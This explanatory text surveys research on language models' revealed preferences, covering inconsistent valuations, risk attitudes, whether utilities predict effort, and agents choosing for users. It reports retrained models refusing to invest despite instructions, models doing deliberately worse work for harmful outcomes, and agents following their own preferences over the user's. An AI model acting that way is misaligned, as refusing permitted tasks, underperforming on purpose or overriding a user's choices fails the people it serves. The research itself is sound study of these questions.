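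Language models can also rank items consistently while assigning them inconsistent dollar values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had language models judge how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $10. The models' judgments violated this rule so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully.

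### Risk preferences and alignment training

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67 percent chance of losing the bet and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so an investor indifferent to risk would bet everything. Some models did so consistently, while others bet little or nothing. Each model behaved much the same across tasks and stakes, but even closely related models could differ widely.

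The researchers then trained some of the models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. Some of the retrained models refused to invest, and the caution persisted even when they were prompted to enjoy risk.

The betting task states the odds, so pessimism about them probably doesn't explain the models' choices. But the models may have learned that a responsible assistant doesn't gamble, which is different from a general dislike of risk. Ouyang and colleagues also had models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and forecast how much the companies would invest. Light or moderate training sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy training made them too low. Since a forecast expresses a belief, heavy training seems to have affected the beliefs models report as well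 as the bets they choose.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) tries to separate beliefs from preferences by asking a model for probabilities as well as decisions. Suppose a model gives a payment a 20 percent chance of being fraudulent and blocks it. That decision implies that the model treats a missed fraud as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If the decision was actually based on a probability of 40 percent, the ratio only has to be at least 1.5. The paper therefore measures how much these ratios change when a different prompt elicits the probabilities.

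### Whether elicited preferences predict behaviour

People often work harder for a cause they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of its other choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged best.

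Three other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. If the fitted utilities motivated the models, work done for a preferred outcome should have won more often:

| Comparison | How often the first kind of work won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
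| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in utility did not change that. The other results show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it. The models did worse work for harmful outcomes, so the stakes could affect their work in some cases. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time, and a preference might affect what a model chooses without affecting how well it writes. They cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

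*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in standard preference tests than in strategic games. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models choose between pairs of tasks and carry out the ones they chose, so the choices had consequences.

### Agents that choose for someone else

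When a language model acts as someone's agent, its choices should reflect that person's preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses the choices of models acting as travel agents to estimate their willingness to pay for features such as a view. The estimates differed between models and changed strongly with the information about the user in the prompt. Some change is desirable because users want different things, so an economist would need to know the users' preferences to tell whether a model had responded well or arbitrarily.

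People can convey their preferences to an agent by writing instructions or by showing it their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares the two in an experiment with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. People who showed certain biases more often were harder to predict from either kind of information, especially from written instructions.

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) examines when an observer could tell that an agent was following its own preferences instead of the user's. In this model, the agent follows the user's preferences with probability $\alpha$ and its own otherwise. Both sets of preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to any number of options. If the two sets differ and the agent sometimes follows each, removing an option from the menu can change how often it chooses one remaining option relative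 to another. An observer who sees both the agent's choices and the user's can then work out $\alpha$ and both sets of preferences.

An observer who sees only the agent's choices can usually recover both sets of preferences if there are at least four options, but she can't tell which set is the user's and which is the agent's. Suppose an agent's bookings fit a taste for trains 80 percent of the time and a taste for planes 20 percent of the time. The user may like trains and have an agent that usually obeys her, or she may like planes and have one that usually ignores her. The bookings would be the same in both cases, so the observer would have to ask the user or watch her book a trip without the agent.
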